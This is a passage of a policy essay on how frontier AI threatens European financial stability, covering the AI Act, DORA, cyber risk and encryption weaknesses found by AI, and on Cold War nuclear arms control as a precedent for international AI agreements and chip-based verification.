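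The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The "good enough" European model in the earlier calculation, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, would slightly exceed this threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission enforces these rules and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

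This should help banks indirectly, because a developer that prevents criminals from misusing its model makes banks harder to attack. But the Act does not address whether many banks use the same model or what they would do without it.

The Act also sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. In finance, these are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. The Act is mainly meant to protect people from unfair or dangerous decisions, and an AI agent's sale of a bond at a bad moment does not wrong any particular person.

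### What the rules leave out

Financial markets have many trading rules, but they predate AI agents. EU law requires firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Firms' reports to authorities must also identify the algorithm behind each trade, but they don't identify the AI model behind the algorithm. Two funds could use the same model under different names, and the authorities would have no easy way of noticing before both sold at once. Adding the model to the report would be a small change, and it would let researchers measure how similar AI traders are. The legal gap is larger for collusion without communication, which no rule clearly bans. In its warning, the ESRB deals only with cyber risk and requests no action on either problem.

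Cyber security has the fullest set of rules, but the ESRB wrote in July that "no fully effective mitigation framework" existed for the increased risk. One reason is that a bank can't repair software it doesn't own. DORA makes the bank responsible for managing its suppliers, but a small bank has little influence over a company the size of Microsoft. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported in December that authorities faced calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of software and devices to deal with security holes throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027.

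The rules do the least to protect access to foreign models. No European authority can order an American company to keep serving a bank when the US government has told it to stop. DORA's exit plans should help a bank that has an alternative to switch to, but they are compulsory only for critical functions. The AI Act gives the Commission powers to restrict a dangerous model in Europe, which don't help a bank that has lost access to a model.

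Authorities also have trouble seeing where firms use AI. Under DORA, firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and give it to supervisors. The register would probably show a direct contract with Anthropic, but a model built into a payments program or a cloud service may appear only as software. The ESRB points out that firms themselves may struggle to find out where they use AI, since models turn up in customer services, internal agents and suppliers' products.

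### Warnings after the speech

The ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* returned to cyber risk in a special feature, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026). According to EconoTimes, the review found that cheap autonomous tools may make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for frontier models and regulation slows their decisions. It also found that publicly disclosed cyberattacks had increased considerably in recent years. That fits the other evidence, although disclosed attacks are an imperfect measure. DORA and similar laws make firms report more incidents, so the count could rise even if the number of attacks didn't.

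In a risk assessment the same month, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the ESA for banks, recommended that banks detect and contain attacks sooner, improve their response and recovery, and share more information. It also recommended tests in which hired experts imitate real attackers. These tests would fill a gap in the 2024 exercise by checking whether a bank notices the intruders. They are expensive and take months, so most banks can't run them often. AI could make them much cheaper, judging by the $168 it typically cost to break into a hardened network with GPT-6.2 Astra.

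Lagarde told a banking congress in Frankfurt on 20 November that AI combined with cyber threats was the worry "that keeps me awake", and that "toxic states" might be financing some of the attackers. Ranking cyber risk above the other two dangers looks right for now. Criminals were already using AI against companies that autumn, while AI herding had been shown mostly in the laboratory and the June loss of access had done little damage. The ranking might change quickly if Washington imposed another export control.

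Cornelia Holthausen, a senior ECB official who works on financial stability, also warned of multiple risks from rapid technological change, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

A fall in AI share prices is a separate danger. It could happen even if every model worked safely, because investors had expected too much profit. Pension funds and other shareholders would lose money, and so would lenders if companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres. Lagarde raised the issue of high valuations of American technology shares as ESRB Chair in December 2025, according to Debrecen Sun's *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance* (2025). Press accounts of her October 2026 speech do not mention share prices, so she seems to have left the subject out. It became more pressing within weeks. EconoTimes reported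 that by 20 November sharp falls had left markets in a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. The debt behind the data centres is a greater concern than the share losses themselves, because losses on shares that people bought with their own money rarely cause a banking crisis.

### The encryption announcement of 5 December

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies wrote that they had made the discoveries separately and had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography,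 which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

Britain's NCSC, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, which is common in online finance.

Banks use cryptography to prove who is sending a payment and to stop others reading or changing it. If an attacker could forge a bank's digital signature, a false payment order could look genuine, and patching or closer monitoring might not reveal it. A broken algorithm would also affect every bank that used it, however well each had protected its own network. This dependence is more widely shared than in the CrowdStrike case, because all the suppliers may use the same mathematics.

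European authorities had already told banks what to do about this, though for a different reason. Lagarde in her 2024 speech and Buch in her letter both treated quantum computers as the threat to encryption. Buch wrote that the switch to post-quantum cryptography might take longer than other measures but "must start now", and promised a separate letter. The danger no longer depends on anyone building a large quantum computer, so banks have less reason to assume they can delay the switch until one exists.

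The two companies moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027, while a 2025 EU plan aims for high-risk uses to switch by the end of 2030. Banks would struggle to meet the companies' date because they must find every place they use the old methods, including cash machines and old programs, and then coordinate the changes with suppliers and other banks. They also can't tell what to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak, so Europe's supervisors should try to find out, at least in confidence. The US government heard first and then told Britain, which is another example of the unequal access the ESRB complained about in June.

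### Early action or enough rules already?

The ESAs called DORA and the AI Act "a solid foundation" for dealing with frontier models in the same month that the ESRB wrote that no fully effective framework existed. The two positions differ less than they appear to. DORA already requires banks to patch their systems, test them and prepare for a supplier's failure. Buch wrote that AI makes known risks larger and faster but does "not introduce entirely new risks". The attacks of autumn 2026 support this, since basic security would have stopped nearly all of them. For cyber risk, enforcing the existing rules would therefore do more good at first than writing new ones.

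A new law written around the attacks of 2026 would also probably be out of date by the time banks had to follow it. The Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and it began to apply more than four years later. The best models doubled their average progress through the 32-step attack in about half a year.

Rules can also make banks less safe. The staff who fill in a supervisor's forms are often the same people who install security patches. In July the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on their defences. The ESRB acknowledged in its July note that required testing and approval of changes, which exist for good reasons, can slow a bank's response. Approval can also delay defensive AI tools. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, so if a bank takes six months to approve such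 a tool, criminals may already have a model as good as the one inside it.

The objection that regulation slows useful adoption is weaker when authorities ask only for information. Naming the AI model in a trade report does not stop a firm from using it, though it would cost firms something and be a nuisance for those that change models every few weeks. But if AI traders ever cause a crash, investigators can't find out which models they used, or what a trading agent read before it placed an order, unless someone recorded it at the time. These requirements make sense now, while few asset managers let AI trade, because building records into new systems is cheaper than adding them to old ones.

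Limits on what AI may do in markets are harder to justify this early. Nobody knows yet whether AI traders are more alike than the people they replace, and a rule forcing firms to use different models might push some towards worse ones. Authorities could wait for data before imposing such limits, provided they start collecting it.

Waiting is riskier for encryption and access to models, because the danger can arrive within a day, while preparations take years. In both cases, banks and governments can usefully begin mostly by spending and planning, with little need for new prohibitions. The ECB could start by sending the letter on encryption that it promised in July.

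## Cold War nuclear agreements as a precedent for cooperation on AI

European authorities can prepare banks for trouble, but they have little say over which AI models American and Chinese companies build. Lagarde said that influencing those choices would take global cooperation. According to Anadolu Ajansı, she cited as a precedent the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited their nuclear forces and worked to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even while they competed.

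She also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who described the future as a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it, and wanted wisdom to win. The line comes from the chapter on AI in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018, a few months after his death. With nuclear weapons, wisdom lagged at first. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, but the superpowers did not agree to limit their missiles until May 1972, when each already had thousands of warheads.

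### Bologna and Venice

Lagarde had set out the idea in more detail in a lecture in Bologna on 5 March, *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty* (Lagarde, 2026). She compared the present with the 1920s, when new technology spread quickly while trade between countries broke down, and policymakers treated these as separate matters. After the crash of 1929, no international framework was left to coordinate a response.

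Lagarde argued that AI depends on trade even more than the technologies of the 1920s did. Ford could make cars almost entirely within Michigan, but no country can make advanced AI chips alone. China refines about 90% of critical minerals and rare earths, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the final stage of chip production. She cited an estimate that self-sufficient chip industries in every major region would cost more than $1 trillion up front and raise prices by 35–65%.

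Lagarde proposed cooperation in layers, so that if one fails, the others still hold. The broadest layer is reform of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. A narrower one is closer cooperation among allies, including joint export controls. The narrowest is "minimum viable cooperation with rivals", for which she called Cold War arms control a partial precedent. Rivals could promise to keep essential supplies moving in times of tension. They could also agree on a basic code of conduct for AI, beginning with openness about the most dangerous capabilities and with ways to manage incidents before they escalate.

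The layers are probably less independent than she suggested. If each had a 50% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together only one time in eight. But a serious dispute between the United States and China could paralyse the World Trade Organization, divide allies over which side to take and end talks between the two countries, all at the same time.

Lagarde referred to the Cold War again on 17 June at a symposium on AI and work in Venice, five days after the American order that cut off two Anthropic models. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*, she said that Europe depended on a handful of companies in a single country. Stan described her call for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation as unprecedented for a sitting ECB president, although she had made a similar comparison in Bologna.

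The Venice version differed in one respect. In October Lagarde cited both arms control, which limits countries that already have a weapon, and non-proliferation, which stops other countries from getting it. The two would affect Europe very differently because it has few frontier models to limit.

### What the nuclear agreements did

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes with the help of other members, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

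The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium on site, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect quickly if a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for one bomb. At first they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, which had signed the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and many countries have since accepted wider inspections.

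In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

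The superpowers signed two agreements in May 1972. One imposed a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

Limiting missile defences kept both sides vulnerable, which reduced the temptation to attack and the need to build more missiles. Suppose one country could destroy 900 of its rival's 1,000 missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the remaining 100. It might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would build more missiles to prevent that.

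Under the 1972 agreements, each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, without sending inspectors to missile bases, and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. This worked fairly well. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. In Bologna, Lagarde summed up Cold War arms control as "trust but verify", but Ronald Reagan made that Russian proverb famous only in the 1980s, when a new treaty introduced inspections on the ground.

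The missile agreement had a large gap because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so a force of 1,000 missiles could grow from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the limit. The ABM Treaty lasted longer, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The Biological Weapons Convention, a third treaty from 1972, shows the risk of an agreement without inspections. It banned a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't tell from satellite images whether a laboratory is making vaccines or anthrax.

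### How good the checks have to be

Fear of nuclear war helped the superpowers to agree. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 they came close to a war that would have destroyed both, and within a year they had set up an emergency line between Washington and Moscow and banned most nuclear tests. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear arms, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority in an agreement. But fear of a rival also gives each side a reason to cheat first, so agreements need checks.

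A simple game shows how good the checks must be. Suppose two countries each gain 6 if both limit their most powerful models and 4 if both race. If one secretly races while the other keeps its promise, the cheater gains 8 and the other gains 1. Without checks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain only 4.

Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other country to start racing too. The cheat can expect 8(1 − p) + 4p, so honesty pays if p is at least one-half. The general condition is:

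p ≥ (gain from cheating − gain from the agreement) / (gain from cheating − gain from racing)

This condition has the same form as the one for collusion between traders, except that the chance of being caught replaces patience. Collusion and arms control both depend on noticing when someone cheats, although the public wants only arms control to succeed.

If the gain from cheating is 20 instead of 8, inspectors have to catch seven of every eight cheats. In 1972 a few dozen hidden missiles would have gained either side little, because the other could still have retaliated, so imperfect checks were good enough. A government that believes a six-month lead in AI could decide a war would want much better checks. The people most enthusiastic about AI's military power may therefore be the hardest to satisfy with a treaty, even if they are also the most frightened.

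### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest problem with the precedent is that anyone who has an AI model can copy it, whereas a country that wants a second bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium. Sending even a trillion-parameter model over a connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours, and border inspectors would not notice the transfer.

Once a company has released a model's parameters, no treaty can get them back. An AI version of the NPT would therefore have to stop companies from publishing their models as well as spies from stealing them. Lagarde wanted to keep the technology away from people who would misuse it, which is no longer possible for models already on the internet.

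Civilian use also makes inspections harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is most difficult when a technology is common throughout the economy and its military and civilian uses look alike. Civilian and military uranium are easier to tell apart. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, while weapons-grade uranium typically contains about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. Inspectors have no such measurement for an AI model that finds security holes, because banks and thieves can use the same model.

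Inspectors could also learn too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that a rival can exploit what it sees. Satellites could count missile silos without showing how to build a better missile. An inspector with free access to a data centre might take the AI model or customers' private data.

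The fact that companies make the models is a smaller obstacle to a treaty, because governments can make companies cooperate if they want to. Inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and the US government got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. A treaty is more likely to fail because governments don't want inspections than because they can't control their companies.

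A more serious difficulty is that cyber attackers are hard to trace, as Lagarde has pointed out. A missile's path shows where it came from, so each superpower would have known whom to retaliate against. But a government could break an agreement on AI through a criminal gang and deny involvement. This weakens promises about how countries use AI more than limits on how they build it.

The shared fear of AI is also weaker than the fear of nuclear war was. Everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima, while governments still disagree about how much damage AI could do. The encryption weaknesses announced on 5 December may narrow that disagreement, since American and Chinese banks both depend on encryption that an AI model might break. But without an attack, the announcement is unlikely to frighten governments as much as the Cuban missile crisis did.

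### Counting chips instead of models

The most promising reply is to count the chips used to train the models, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium rather than knowledge of physics. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The concentrated supply chain that Lagarde described in Bologna as a weakness would help inspectors, who could start a register of chips at a few factories.

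Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. With chips like those in the estimate for European data centres, a country that wanted to train such a model in secret would need:

| Time to train | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 320,000 | 480 megawatts |
| One year | 79,000 | 120 megawatts |
| Three years | 26,000 | 40 megawatts |

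A treaty wouldn't need to make cheating impossible if it made cheating slow enough. A secret data centre drawing 480 megawatts would be very hard to hide from satellites and from anyone watching the electricity grid. A 40-megawatt one could pass for an ordinary factory, but after three years its model might be badly out of date.

Inspectors would also have to check that known data centres do only what their owners declare. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code that changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal the model. An inspector later picks some chips at random and asks the owner to show which training run produced their fingerprints. To confirm the answer, a computer that both sides trust repeats a small part of the run and checks that it leads from one saved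 version of the model to the next.

Random checks can work with a small sample. If a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a banned run, an inspector who checks 300 registered chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That holds whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. Random checks don't help with chips that never appeared on the register, so the records have to begin at the factory.

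Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how inspections worked under several kinds of nuclear agreement. Baker concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, but only if governments prepare. They would need inspection methods that protect secrets, and at least a partial system running before they have the political will for a full one.

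Counting chips is a less reliable check than counting plutonium, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a given model, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes a year to train on 80,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on 10,000 chips two years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit on chips, and it would cover more and more ordinary data centres.

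A limit on training could also repeat the mistake of 1972, when a limit on launchers encouraged the superpowers to put more warheads on each missile. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of a permitted model by letting it work longer on each task or by running thousands of copies together. Even a perfect limit on training would not restrict existing models, which can already complete long cyberattacks and fit on a single server with eight chips.

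Chip inspections could slow the arrival of more dangerous AI models, giving banks time to patch their systems. But they could not keep most of the world from having such models, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons.

### Would an agreement only slow America down?

Lagarde argued that it would be short-sighted of Washington to see an agreement only as a brake. Her argument is stronger than it appears in press accounts, because an agreement that slows everyone can preserve a lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did this for the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow wrote much of it together in the middle of the Cold War, partly because both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries.

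The size of the American lead matters too. If China's best models are only a few months behind, racing gives the United States a few months of advantage at a time, and rivals soon gain each new American capability, followed by anyone who can download a model. Giving up a ten-year lead would be a much greater sacrifice.

American officials could reply that a lead of a few months is small because it is hard to keep, and that slowing down would shrink it further if China cheated. They could also point out that slower progress would delay new medicines and reduce growth. Lagarde could hardly dismiss that, since she has urged Europe to adopt AI faster to raise productivity.

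China may be just as hard to persuade. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international agency. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, 2021) examines the plan. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused to stop work on a weapon that its rival already had. China would have a similar reason to refuse a freeze on AI that left American companies permanently ahead. It might accept equal limits more readily once it had caught up, as the Soviet Union did in 1972, but by then the models would be more dangerous.

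Europe would have mixed feelings about an AI version of the NPT. It might have to give up any hope of training the most powerful models. But the NPT also promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a similar promise of access to AI for cyber defence would be close to what the ESRB asked for in its June warning. If the limit on models were set high enough, Europe could still develop the "good enough" models that Lagarde wants.

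### Where Washington, Beijing and Brussels stood

No treaty limited frontier models when Lagarde spoke, and none seems to have followed by early December 2026. The broadest statement on the subject was still the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause serious harm. The United States and China both signed it, but it set no limits and provided for no inspections.

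The United States and China also held talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is sensible, but it was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand over that decision and neither has to prove that it is complying.

The United States then turned against global rules. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI, which writes reports and has no power to regulate. A government that objects to such a panel is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres any time soon.

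China has been much friendlier to international institutions, at least in public. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and it supports a central role for the UN. But hosting a new organisation requires Beijing to give up little. China's willingness to accept limits would be easier to judge if it offered to register its chips or stop releasing its most capable models.

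The EU had binding rules for its own market but little influence over the two countries that mattered most. In September 2024, the EU and the United States, then under Biden, signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and sets no limits on model capabilities.

The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported in April that some regulators also doubted there would be a coordinated global response, given the political tensions and the war in the Middle East. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, worried that rules introduced too early could miss their target or distort the technology, but that waiting too long could let things get out of control.

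By October, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, was warning that AI's risks could exceed its opportunities. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that she favoured a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments. This approach is far weaker than a treaty but may be closer to what Washington would accept.

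### A pact to protect the financial system

A narrower agreement could protect the financial systems that all the competing countries use, without limiting their competition over AI. China holds hundreds of billions of dollars in American government bonds, and European and American banks owe each other money every day, so none of these governments would gain much from a payment system that nobody trusts.

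*Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich, 2017) proposed a similar agreement, in which the G20 countries would promise not to tamper with financial institutions' data and to help each other when someone did. The proposal focused on changes to data and left ordinary spying alone. This makes it more realistic, because governments are unlikely to stop spying on each other but might agree not to tamper with each other's bank records. An updated version could cover attacks by AI agents and leave out sanctions, which Washington would refuse to give up.

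The pact could also require countries to warn each other about dangerous discoveries. The first government to learn of a discovery like the encryption weaknesses might have 72 hours to tell the other members' central banks which encryption methods to replace, without explaining how to break them. Intelligence agencies would object, because they sometimes want to keep a weakness secret for their own use. Exempting them could make the rule ineffective, so the warning requirement would probably be the hardest clause to negotiate.

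Emergency contacts would be easier to establish. If payments in Frankfurt and Shanghai began to fail on the same morning, each side would want to know quickly whether the other was the attacker or another victim. The hotline between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose, and it didn't require either government to give up any missiles. Such contacts would fit well with Lagarde's proposal in Bologna to manage incidents before they escalate.

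Attackers would still be hard to trace, but the pact could require each member to help with investigations. If an attack on a European clearing house passed through servers in a member country, the victim might never prove who ordered it, but could easily see whether that country handed over the servers' records within a week. A member that refused every time would be openly breaking the agreement. Developers could help by keeping records of what customers do with the models that are best at hacking, though they couldn't do this for open-weight models.

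Some governments would stay out of a financial pact or cheat on it. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and a country that earns money this way has little reason to stop. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been useful without North Korea, and a financial pact could be too if the United States, China and the EU worked together to trace thefts and freeze the stolen money.

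Banking regulation may be the better precedent for such a pact. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from these countries meet, has agreed on capital standards for banks since 1988. The standards have no legal force, but members write them into their own laws, more or less faithfully, because they don't want their banks to look unsafe. The ECB has a seat on the committee, which it would not have at an arms-control summit. Breeden also wants central banks to cooperate globally on AI. Central banks can't promise what their countries' spies will do, so governments would have to agree to any ban on attacks. But central banks could set up emergency contacts, share warnings and rehearse a joint response without waiting for a treaty.
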